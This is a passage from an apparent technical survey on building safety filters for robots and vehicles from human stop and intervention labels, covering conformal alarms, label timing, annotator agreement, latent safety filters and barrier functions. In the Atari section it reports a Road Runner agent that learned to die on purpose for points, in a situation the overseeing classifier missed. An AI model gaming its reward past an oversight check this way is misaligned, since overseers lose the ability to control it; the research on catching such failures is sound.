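A supervisor's pessimism and delay can cancel out. At 10 m/s, a supervisor who believes the vehicle can brake at only 2.5 m/s² will see danger at 20 m and, with a one-second delay, mark 10 m, as a perfect supervisor would. At 20 m/s, the same supervisor would mark 60 m instead of 40 m. An engineer who collects stops at only one speed cannot separate the two errors.

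*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) finds that a person's decision to correct a robot depends on the robot's preceding motion as well as its current state. The same person might stop a vehicle that has been swerving but let a steady one pass through the same point at the same speed. A set of states therefore cannot reproduce such judgements exactly.

### Vetoes in Atari games

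In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could keep a reinforcement learning agent from causing any catastrophes, even while it was still learning. Two of them watched agents play slowed-down Atari games for about four and a half hours, blocking catastrophic actions and substituting safe ones. They then trained a classifier on the recorded decisions, and it took over the blocking at full speed.

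Saunders and colleagues chose arbitrary catastrophes: the paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong, the agent shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and the agent dying on the first level in Road Runner. The right action could prevent each of these at the last moment, which makes the unsafe set barely larger than the failure set. The overseers therefore needed almost no foresight, whereas a supervisor of the braking vehicle would have to look much further ahead.

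In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. The Pong classifier also worked on agents that were not used to train it, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Another agent, which received large penalties for catastrophes but was not blocked from causing them, never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because it kept forgetting what it had learned about them.

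Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early classifier kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, a situation the classifier did not recognise, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

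They also worked out the cost of the labels. The human time is the time per label, times the number of observations per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. For Pong this came to

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The middle number was small only because an untrained agent keeps trying forbidden actions. Failures take longer to find as the agent improves. Once it had learned to avoid forbidden actions, it attempted one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

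Interventions remain a common source of labels in robot learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most systems that use them still rely on the operator to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its method trains a second agent to do these jobs and keeps the human as a backup.

*ValueFormer* (2026) shows how much takeovers can add to manual labels. Its training data came from a set of 134 robot runs with 333 takeovers. With manual labels alone, the detector flagged 35% of mistakes before the operator reacted. Adding takeover labels raised this to 95% at the same false-alarm rate and increased the typical warning time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. But the test also treated the operator's takeovers as the truth, so a mistake the operator overlooked would not count as a miss.

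### Learning an alarm from stopped flights

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for robots that seldom fail and so produce few failures to label. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops a run when it becomes unsafe. The method stores the last state of every stopped run, along with states from the safe runs. During a new run, it subtracts the robot's distance to the nearest safe state from its distance to the nearest stop state, and sounds the alarm when the result falls below a threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the alarm misses at most a chosen share of the runs that the person would have stopped.

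Their experiment with the fewest failures, 25, used no human labels. A simulated quadcopter flew among obstacles that its controller did not know about, and the simulator ended each run on collision. Without the alarm, 52% of flights crashed. With the alarm set to miss at most 20% of failures, none of the 50 test flights crashed, although the alarm went off often.

For the next experiment, one author watched 200 simulated quadcopter flights towards a gate and stopped 45 of them when the quadcopter had veered so far that it seemed unlikely to get through. The alarm used only the camera images. Feldman and colleagues fitted it to 30 stopped and 100 safe flights, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit for every image compression method they tried. The choice of method mainly affected the number of false alarms.

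An alarm counts as successful even if it sounds in the same frame in which the labeller would have stopped the flight. So if the labeller tends to stop flights a second too late, an alarm that comes a second too late still satisfies the guarantee.

In another experiment, an author watched 100 simulated flights through a furnished room and flagged 52. In the flagged flights, the quadcopter had flown too close to a table or tried to go under it, passed through a ladder instead of around it, or come too near the gate. These judgements are partly subjective, and a more lenient labeller would have flagged fewer flights. Feldman and colleagues used the labels to modify the controller and then flew a real quadcopter 30 times. It passed higher above the table and no longer went through the ladder.

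Labels from one policy cover only the mistakes that policy makes. In the simulation with unknown obstacles, Feldman and colleagues told the controller to treat the region around the labelled collisions as an obstacle. The collision rate fell only from 52% to 32%, because the quadcopter now hit the corners of the real obstacles, which the labelled region did not cover. The rate fell to 14% when they instead let the original controller fly until the alarm sounded and then steered the quadcopter towards a recorded safe flight.

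### Choosing the moment to mark

A recording of a collision shows when the failure happened but not when the last chance to avoid it passed. One shortcut is to move the label back by a fixed interval. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) does this for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is partly unknown and need to know when to abort. The flights are simulated, and no pilot labelled them, although the paper mentions pilot interventions as a possible source of labels. A flight fails when its lateral acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the label goes on the observation 0.25 seconds earlier to give the pilot time to react.

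With data from 50 failed flights, the alarm kept its average miss rate within the chosen limit. However, it did no better than a simple check of the predicted acceleration against the 0.5 g limit, so the labels added nothing where a formula was available. A quarter of a second is also very little time to react. The test drivers in California took more than three times as long after an alert, though a pilot in the middle of a planned manoeuvre may be quicker.

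No fixed interval suits every state. The vehicle coasting at 10 m/s is 2.5 m from the wall 0.25 seconds before impact, already deep inside the unsafe set. Its last chance to brake in time came one second before impact, and at 20 m/s it would come two seconds before.

Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, faced the same problem with videos of simulated road accidents. The dataset did not give the time of each collision, so they found the first collision frame by hand and labelled it and everything after it as unsafe. They labelled the five frames before it, half a second of driving, as safe states with unsafe controls. They labelled everything earlier as safe, along with every control in the accident-free videos.

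On the approach to the wall, this rule produces several errors. At 10 m/s, the five frames show the vehicle between 5 m and 1 m from the wall, where no control can prevent a crash. The crash became unavoidable when the vehicle kept coasting at 10 m from the wall, and the rule labels that decision as safe. The five states are correctly outside the failure set, but Yang and Sibai used the labels to train barrier functions, and no true barrier function could count those states as safe.

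Yang and Sibai themselves doubt the rule. They point out that states so close to a collision might already be unsafe, that earlier controls might also have been at fault, and that some controls in the accident-free videos may have been dangerous but happened to turn out well. None of their barrier-based filters recognised more than 54% of the unsafe controls on average. They blame both the labels and errors in the learned dynamics, but they scored the filters against labels made by the same rule, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

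Instructions to annotators, including the prompts that researchers now give to AI models that label video, differ on which moment to mark. *FailPatch* (2026) prompts for the earliest visible mistake and explicitly excludes the moment when failure has become irreversible. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) prompts for the earliest irreversible mistake or the point where the robot is clearly beyond recovery, which is much closer to the edge of the unsafe set. Pooling the two kinds of label would mix states that the robot can still recover from with states that it can't.

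*ProTracer* (2026) marks, in hindsight, the earliest deviation from which the robot never recovered. A dropped object doesn't count if the robot picks it up again and finishes the task. The label therefore depends on what the policy did next as well as on what was possible. If the vehicle should have begun braking at 15 m and never did, the mark goes at 15 m, even though the vehicle could still have stopped at that point. *PREFAIL* (2026) comes closest to what a safety filter needs, because it scores warnings against the latest moment at which an intervention would still work. A correct warning after that moment counts as an error.

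### How well people agree

People can be very consistent when they mark the times of sharp physical events. For *RoboInF* (2026), one annotator marked the times of 24 contacts between objects in robot videos, then marked them again at least a day later. The two sets of times differed by 0.052 seconds on average, in which an object moving at 10 m/s travels about half a metre. This test did not measure whether two people would agree.

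*RoboGaze* (2026) had 914 clips independently annotated twice. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.74 on whether a clip contained a failure, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less on when the failure happened. When both marked the same event, their marks overlapped for 61% of the total time that either covered, about the same as two four-second marks that start a second apart. They agreed even less on how serious the failures were, scoring 0.58 on a scale similar to kappa.

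Agreement was lower on longer clips, with a kappa of 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips of more than 80 seconds. The overlap in time also fell, from 64% to 50%. An engineer can therefore expect better labels from short clips, as long as each one shows enough of what came before.

In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), two annotators reviewed the same robot runs and agreed 92.5% of the time, and a third person resolved their disagreements to produce reference labels. Labels from Google's Gemini model matched the reference 82.2% of the time, measured by the overlap between the sets of failure codes. Having a third person settle disputes works well when one annotator has overlooked something, but less well for judgements such as rough handling, because the final label then hides a difference of opinion.

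To keep such differences visible, Feldman and colleagues suggest fitting a separate alarm region to each person's stops and checking how many of the other person's stops it contains. If each region contains about the share of the other's stops that its calibration guarantees, the engineer can pool the data. Otherwise, the filter can keep both regions and sound the alarm in either, which follows the more cautious judgement in every state but raises more false alarms. They have not yet tried this on a real disagreement, because each of their sets of human labels came from a single person.

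## Training a classifier to stand for the failure set

People label only some frames, but the safety computation needs a margin for every state the agent might reach. A classifier trained on the labelled frames can give a number for any new camera image, and the computation uses these numbers as its margin function. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a complete filter this way in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* and called it a *latent safety filter*. In its hardest test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

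### From camera images to a filter

The first step is to train a world model on recorded runs. One colour image from the arm's cameras contains almost 200,000 numbers, far too many for a safety computation. The model's encoder compresses each observation into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Neither part needs a formula for how a soft bag moves. The recordings must include some failures, because the model can't predict a spill if its training data contains nothing like one.

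Next, someone labels the recordings to mark the failure set, not the unsafe set. For the Skittles task, the lead author labeled 1,300 recordings in about two and a half hours, or seven seconds each. This was quick because spilled sweets stay spilled, so each recording needed only one mark, with every frame before it counted as safe and every frame after it as failed.

The classifier l(z) is a small neural network trained to give positive numbers for safe frames and negative numbers for failures. Its loss, called a two-sided hinge loss, is

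L = (1/N_safe) Σ max(0, δ − l(z⁺)) + (1/N_fail) Σ max(0, δ + l(z⁻))

Here z⁺ runs over the N_safe safe examples, z⁻ runs over the N_fail failures, and δ is a positive constant. With δ = 0.75, a safe frame adds 0.5 to its sum if its output is 0.25, 1 if its output is −0.25, and nothing if its output is 0.75 or higher. If δ were zero, the network could reach zero loss by outputting zero everywhere. The loss averages each sum separately, so rare failures still count. With 100 failure frames and 9,900 safe ones, each failure frame weighs as much as 99 safe ones.

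The fourth step solves the discounted safety Bellman equation inside the world model, with l(z) as the margin. The only change is that it averages the next state's value over all the next latent states possible under the model. This average can hide a risk, because an action that leads to a value of +1 or −0.5 with equal probability scores +0.25 and looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the worst of several samples could replace the average.

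In the vehicle experiment described below, the latent state has 544 numbers, too many to compute V on a grid, so reinforcement learning trains a network for V together with a safety policy, which is trained to pick the action with the highest value. Training uses runs simulated by the model, so the robot doesn't have to cause more real failures, such as spilling sweets, while the filter learns. Each simulated run starts from a recorded observation, and in the vehicle experiment it ends after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from anything in the data.

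At run time, a switching filter checks V at the latent state that the world model predicts, and the safety policy takes over unless V is above a threshold ε. In theory ε should be zero, but practitioners often leave room for numerical errors and delays, so Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in one experiment and 0.3 in another. Later filters keep the classifier and the threshold. For example, in *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adapt the filter to errors in the world model, but still learn the margin as a binary classifier and let the user set a threshold at or above zero.

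### A vehicle, two blocks and a bag of sweets

The first experiment used a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a round obstacle. The filter receives an overhead image and the vehicle's heading. The true state has only three numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues could compute the exact unsafe set on a grid and compare the filter's unsafe set with it. They also used the same learning method to train a second value function on the true state and the true margin.

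The image-based value function did almost as well as the one with the true state. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.984, compared with 0.987. It wrongly accepted just over 1% of the states in the true unsafe set as safe, compared with 5% for the other function, but it rejected more safe states. Its safety policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable, and the policy with the true state did so from 246. The experiment shows that images can replace the state, but because the simulator supplied the labels, it doesn't test whether human labels can replace a formula.

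In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The simulator again supplied the labels, based on the angle of each block. In one recorded failure, the classifier's output turned negative only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The value function therefore placed the states between those steps in the unsafe set, although they were not yet in the failure set and nobody had labelled them unsafe. No exact solution exists for a system of this size, so nobody can confirm that the fall became unavoidable at exactly step 14.

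Without a filter, the arm knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs, although its training had penalised this. With the filter, it did so in 20%, and it lifted the green block safely in all the other runs. The difference of eight runs could be partly chance. SQRL, an older method that estimates the probability of a future failure, was tested with the same world model and classifier. At one risk threshold, it allowed failures in 28% of runs. At a stricter one, it allowed them in 22%, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. The results therefore depended heavily on how each method accounted for future failures, even with the same learned failure set.

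The Skittles experiment was the only one with human labels. Its 1,300 recordings consisted of 1,000 runs of random actions, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without a spill and 150 in which sweets fell out. To get a policy that needed a filter, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted a sealed bag by its closed end. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four were a single Skittle and the largest was 24% of the bag, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled most of the sweets.

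When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the bag's closed end, slowed a side-to-side motion and let the person lift the bag by its open end. A better policy, which already lifted the bag correctly, spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one without it.

These results are convincing partly because the score came from counting sweets on a table, which anyone can do, and did not depend on the classifier or on the person who labelled its training data.

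### What the loss leaves undetermined

The hinge loss fixes the sign of the classifier's output but barely constrains its size. Suppose one safe frame shows the bag lying flat and another shows a Skittle at the edge of the opening. Outputs of 50 and 1 give a loss of zero, and so do outputs of 1 and 50. A signed distance would rank the two frames correctly, but the hinge loss doesn't train the classifier to do so.

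Nakamura and colleagues therefore pass the output through the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so that all clearly safe states get nearly the same margin. This removes the arbitrary large numbers but also flattens the function, so if the raw output falls from 6 to 5, the margin changes by less than 0.0001. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, multiply the raw output by 0.1 before applying tanh, and the same fall then changes the margin by about 0.07. The labels give no reason to prefer either scale, so the engineer has to choose one.

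The scale also affects what a threshold means. A margin of 0.3 corresponds to a raw output of 0.31 in the first version and 3.1 in the second, so an engineer can't copy a threshold from one filter to another. A margin of 0.3 also doesn't correspond to a particular distance or time before a spill.

If the classifier fitted perfectly, a small threshold would have no effect. With δ = 0.75, every safe frame would get a margin of at least 0.63 after tanh, and every failure would get −0.63 or less. Ignoring discounting, V is the smallest margin the agent will meet, so it would never fall between those numbers, and thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.4 would all give the same filter. In a real filter, values in that gap come from the way the networks interpolate between examples, so the threshold has to be tuned by experiment.

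### Why barrier functions need a slope

A switching filter can tolerate much of this, because it only checks which side of the threshold V is on. A barrier filter also uses how fast V falls. When an agent acts in discrete steps, the barrier condition is

V(next state) ≥ ρ V(current state)

where ρ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With ρ = 0.9, an action may use up at most a tenth of the remaining value.

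When the vehicle is 15 m from the wall and approaching at 10 m/s, the value computed from the true distance is 5. With ρ = 0.9, the value at the next decision must be at least 4.5. Coasting for the tenth of a second until then would lower it to 4, so the filter applies about half of the available braking.

If an ideal classifier replaces the distance, giving +1 until the vehicle has hit the wall and −1 afterwards, the unsafe set doesn't change, but V becomes +1 everywhere outside it and −1 everywhere inside. At 15 m, coasting and braking both lead to a value of 1, so the filter lets the vehicle coast until 10 m, where only full braking can prevent a collision. The barrier filter now behaves exactly like the switching filter, and changing ρ makes no difference.

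*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem for a simulated car, even with a perfect model and values computed on a grid. With a classifier as the margin, all the sampled actions received similarly high values. With a smoother margin, about half scored visibly lower, so a filter could use the values to identify riskier actions before the last moment.

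They also prove a bound on the slope of V. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the most it can change when the state changes by one unit. Let L_V and L_l be the constants of the discounted value function and the margin function, and let L_f be the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can drive two nearby states apart. If γL_f is below 1, then

L_V ≤ L_l · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

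If the dynamics never move two states farther apart (L_f ≤ 1), V is no steeper than l. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1.005, V can be about twice as steep as l.

The paper concludes that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin, but the inequality proves only that a smooth margin is sufficient. The claim that it is necessary has to rest on examples such as the wall. The condition on γ is also demanding. For the vehicle with ten decisions a second, measured in metres and metres per second, L_f is about 1.05, so γ must stay below about 0.95, which limits the expected look-ahead to about two seconds. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues note that the assumptions may fail in the latent space of a world model and that the bound may be weak when objects make contact. They use the bound as a reason to try smoother margins and claim no guarantee for the resulting filter.

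### Smoother margins from the same labels

Asking people how close each frame is to a spill would be slow, and their numbers would probably be inconsistent. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues keep the yes-or-no labels and change the loss. They borrow a method from generative image models, where a network has to tell real images from artificial ones without its output becoming too steep. The new loss is

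L = λ₁ (mean of l over failures − mean of l over safe examples) + λ₂ · mean of (‖∇l(ẑ)‖ − β)² + λ₃ · L_hinge

The λs are weights. The first term pushes the outputs for safe and failed examples apart. The second is a *gradient penalty*, which penalises any difference between a target β and the slope at ẑ, a random point on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one. Adding a constant to every output would leave both terms unchanged, so the hinge loss, now with δ = 0, is needed to make the output cross zero in the right place.

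In a simulated driving task with two obstacles, the largest change in the margin from one step to the next fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, while the classifier's F1 score went from 0.981 to 0.991. The output is still not a physical distance, because it changes at a roughly steady rate along lines in the latent space, where two states can be far apart because the lighting differs rather than because one is closer to a spill. Some points on those lines may not match any real image.

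Reinforcement learning introduced another error that a smooth margin didn't fix. To check many actions quickly, the filter uses a network Q(z,a) that estimates the value after action a. In the earlier method, this network learned only from actions chosen by the safety policy. A safety policy for the Skittles task might never grasp the bag, so the network would have little data on dragging or lifting it, which are the actions a barrier filter has to evaluate. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore train Q on an equal mix of runs from the safety policy and the task policy. Their filter then samples up to several thousand actions from both policies, keeps those that pass the barrier condition and executes the one closest to the action originally proposed. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds.

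In simulation, the gradient penalty helped less than the headline figures suggest. With the penalty, the barrier filter's average correction to the steering was 45% smaller than that of a switching filter with the same value function, compared with 13% smaller without it. The penalty also raised the switching filter's average correction from 1.5 to 2.0, which inflates the 45% figure. The barrier filter's own average correction was 1.1 with the penalty and 1.3 without. Changing ρ from 0.7 to 0.95 showed the problem more clearly. Without the penalty, the average correction stayed at 1.3, as the wall example would predict, while with the penalty it fell from 1.3 to 1.1.

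The real Skittles task gave stronger evidence. The task policy had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag. Each filter was tested in 60 runs, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, with gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, without gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
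| Barrier, with gradient penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but the first two did so by stopping the robot in runs that would otherwise have ended in one. Only the barrier filter with the smoother margin regularly guided the arm to a safe grasp. Even with that filter, the robot left the bag on the table in 60% of runs from the starting position where the policy alternated between safe and unsafe grasps. Training Q on both policies also helped prevent spills. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, the robot spilled sweets in 20% of runs under the barrier filter when Q had learned only from the safety policy.

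Flat classifiers also cause problems in motion planning. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, plan a simulated robot arm's path by following gradients through a latent space. The standard method adds a penalty based on a collision classifier whose gradient is almost zero far from an obstacle and very large close to it. The penalty therefore has little effect until the arm is near an obstacle, and then the planner gets stuck. They replaced the classifier with a barrier function, trained with a hinge loss and an extra term that penalises steps on which the function falls too fast. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans succeeded, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 classifier settings.

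The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients, because the new planner also corrects each step separately instead of adding a penalty to the overall objective. With randomly placed obstacles, the success rate fell to 33%. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this to the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles and so visited different states from the corrected planner.

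### Filters built on pre-trained vision models

The Skittles filters used image encoders from the DINO family of general-purpose vision models, which had already been trained on large image collections. The encoders stayed frozen while the world model and the classifier were trained on the robot's data. The encoders' earlier training may explain why the original filter still worked with Skittles bags of different colours, although it failed with two kinds of M&M's whose stiffer bags moved differently.

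In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five pre-trained vision encoders in simulation. They tested each one both frozen and fine-tuned on the safety task, and also trained encoders from scratch. Their classifiers used a hinge loss with a gradient penalty.

How well the output then tracked the distance to failure depended on the scene. For a simple car seen from above, the output's correlation with the true distance was mostly above 0.9. In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, a classifier on one frozen version of DINOv2 reached a correlation of only 0.24, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.60. A gradient penalty, which can limit how steep the output is, can't make it track a distance that the features don't represent well.

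Fine-tuning usually made the filters safer, and only two of the 18 had more violations afterward. But it can also make a filter too cautious. In a driving task with hazards on the ground, the car reached its goal in every run without a filter, but in at most 32% of runs with any of the fine-tuned pre-trained encoders. Fine-tuning also changes the latent states, so a world model trained on the old ones can no longer predict them. The engineer must then either retrain the world model or rely on Q alone.

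Tabbara and colleagues conclude that a good failure classifier doesn't guarantee a good filter. Most of their tests can't show this directly, because the filters used the simulator's true distance wherever it was available. The exception was a test in which a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand, where the filter had to use the learned classifier. In that test, DINOv2's full set of image features gave a better fine-tuned classifier than its short summary vector. The correlation with the failure labels was 0.62 for the full set and 0.45 for the summary vector. But the fine-tuned filter with the full set averaged 4.6 violations per run, little better than the 5.0 without a filter, while the one with the summary vector averaged 0.4. They suspect that the full set, with about 75,000 numbers, is too large for the value function to learn from. An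 engineer who chooses an encoder by classification accuracy alone could therefore end up with a worse filter.

Where the safety labels enter training also matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three filters in a simulated maze, each set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter with a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels rejected 16% of safe actions. The filter with a classifier on a frozen world model rejected 30%, and the one whose world model was also trained on the labels rejected 32%. These two rejected more because they had lost most of the information about where an obstacle stood.

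## What the classifier cannot see

The unsafe set can be wrong even when the labels are correct, for reasons that relabelling the recordings won't fix. The camera or the encoder may lose the information that distinguishes a safe state from a failure. The training data may also leave out a dangerous region, or the world model may predict the wrong future.

### Facts missing from the observation

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. Failure meant heating the wax above 72°C. An infrared camera supplied reliable labels. One of the two latent safety filters received only colour images, which can show melting but not temperature, and it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. The other filter also received the infrared images and lifted the pan every time.

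Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, because the observation does not show whether the failure is happening. In a *prediction gap*, the failure is obvious once it happens, but the observation does not show it coming. To produce one, they had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the world model that received only colour images gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the motions that caused a spill. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

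The usual accuracy score can hide an estimation gap. In the wax task, a simple classifier was right 87% of the time with colour images and 97% with infrared. But safe frames were far more common than failures, and with both classes weighted equally, the scores were 63% and 98%. Kim and colleagues prefer to estimate mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the label. The colour images removed about 22% of that uncertainty and the infrared images 80%.

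In the rice task, colour images scored 96% on this measure because it tests only whether a spill is visible now. Finding a prediction gap requires running the world model forward and comparing its predictions with what happened. Even then, an average score can make the gap look small. Over 16-step predictions, the F1 scores were almost equal with touch (0.991) and without it (0.988), but where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right three times out of four.

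A sensor can help even if the robot has it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received colour images but also had to predict the infrared images. With this training, the filter responded better to overheating and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its timing did not improve, because the colour images contained no more information about temperature than before. It intervened earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and at more varied temperatures.

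In the rice trials, each filter's threshold was calibrated to let through about 12% of spills. Each filter then allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials with a filled bottle. With an empty bottle, the filter that used touch allowed 30 of 50 harmless pours, while the filter without touch allowed only 9. Filled and empty bottles look the same on camera, so calibration can make up for the missing information only by causing more false alarms.

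### Facts that the encoder drops

The same problem arises when the camera records the relevant fact but the encoder discards it. The states that an encoder maps to one latent state form a *fiber*. A filter that receives only the latent state must make the same decision about an action in every state on the fiber. If the action is safe in one of those states and dangerous in another, the filter is wrong about one of them, however good its classifier is. A second encoder can recover information that the first one discarded, but only if the camera recorded it.

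Mootz, Amani and Akhavian turn this argument into a number an engineer can count from logged data. Each log entry, or transition, consists of a latent state, an action and a label. The label marks the action as a *hazard* if failure occurs during it or during a fixed backup manoeuvre that follows, such as braking. The labels therefore describe the unsafe set for that backup, not just the failure set.

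Two logged latent states are almost never identical, so they group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose a log contains 100 safe transitions and 15 hazards, spread over four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | accept |
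| B | 30 | 2 | refuse |
| C | 15 | 1 | refuse |
| D | 5 | 12 | refuse |

Cells B, C and D contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions. To prove this for any log, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, along with all the safe transitions in it. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

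(sum of aⱼ over the cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the bound, so no larger minimum is possible.

The bound does not apply directly to a filter in use. Such a filter may be allowed a few misses, and accepting cell C would lower the refusals from 50% to 35% but let through one hazard in 15. Its classifier can also make different decisions within a cell. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If each cell is so small that it contains a single transition, the overlap is zero for any encoder, even a useless one. The overlap is therefore useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution.

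### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues measured the overlap for the three filters in their maze comparison, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The robot's own sensors give the ball's position and velocity, but a block placed at random in the maze appears only in the camera images. Each action is five pushes and counts as a hazard if the ball hits anything before braking to a stop.

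The filters differ in where safety labels enter training, as the table shows. Mootz and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing each latent space into 100 cells and the actions into nine groups. The other columns come from the calibrated filters, which all use the same kind of classifier.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
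| Classifier on the unchanged world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 1.8% | 15% |
| World model also trained on the labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Separate encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 2.1% | 3% |

All three filters meet the same 2% bound, up to sampling error, but the first accepts about one in seven of the hazards that the block causes. The bound is an average over all hazards, and most hazards involve the walls, which a filter can avoid using the ball's position and velocity. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would not notice that the first filter ignores the block.

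A direct test of this used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder made the right decision in both scenes of 86% of the pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised the first filter's figure from 0% to only 10%, so including labels in the training loss does not ensure that the encoder keeps the information they depend on.

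Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a contact. With the separate encoder, it still reached 72% of the goals, and contacts fell to 7% of episodes. The first two filters stopped the robot so often that it reached only 39% and 32% of the goals, respectively.

Overlap does not explain all of these differences. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block had all the relevant information but still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder. Performance evidently also depends on how easily a small classifier can use the information. The results come from one environment and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two designs.

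### Regions that no label covers

A classifier returns a number for every latent state, even one unlike anything in its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can make this worse. Their simulated car had to avoid a region it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a path into that region, the car in the predicted images jumped to a safe place. The classifier correctly labelled the image after the jump as safe, so its label would not trigger the filter.

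Their remedy, called UNISafe, adds a second failure set that contains every transition the world model is too unfamiliar with to predict. The new margin is

l̃ = min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u measures the model's uncertainty about the transition, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the classifier reports a failure or u exceeds ε. The reachability computation then treats both kinds of failure alike, so the filter also intervenes before the robot reaches a state from which it can't avoid unfamiliar territory.

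Seo and colleagues obtain u by training five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state, each with its own estimate of the noise. The networks' predictions tend to agree where training data was plentiful and differ elsewhere. The value of u is the uncertainty of the pooled prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks, so noise that all the networks predict doesn't count as unfamiliarity.

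The measure must account for the action, because the predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction is nonsense, as with the jumping car. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a method that judged only the latent state reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 for the unsafe set, and adding the action raised this to 0.92. Using the networks' disagreement as the measure gave 0.94. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states, so guessing scores 0.5.

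The threshold ε comes from held-out runs in familiar situations, since nobody can collect examples of every unfamiliar one. It limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

How much the second failure set helps depends on the data. Seo and colleagues trained filters for a car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They used 1,000 expert runs, which always kept a safe distance, and a varying number of random runs, some of which hit the obstacle.

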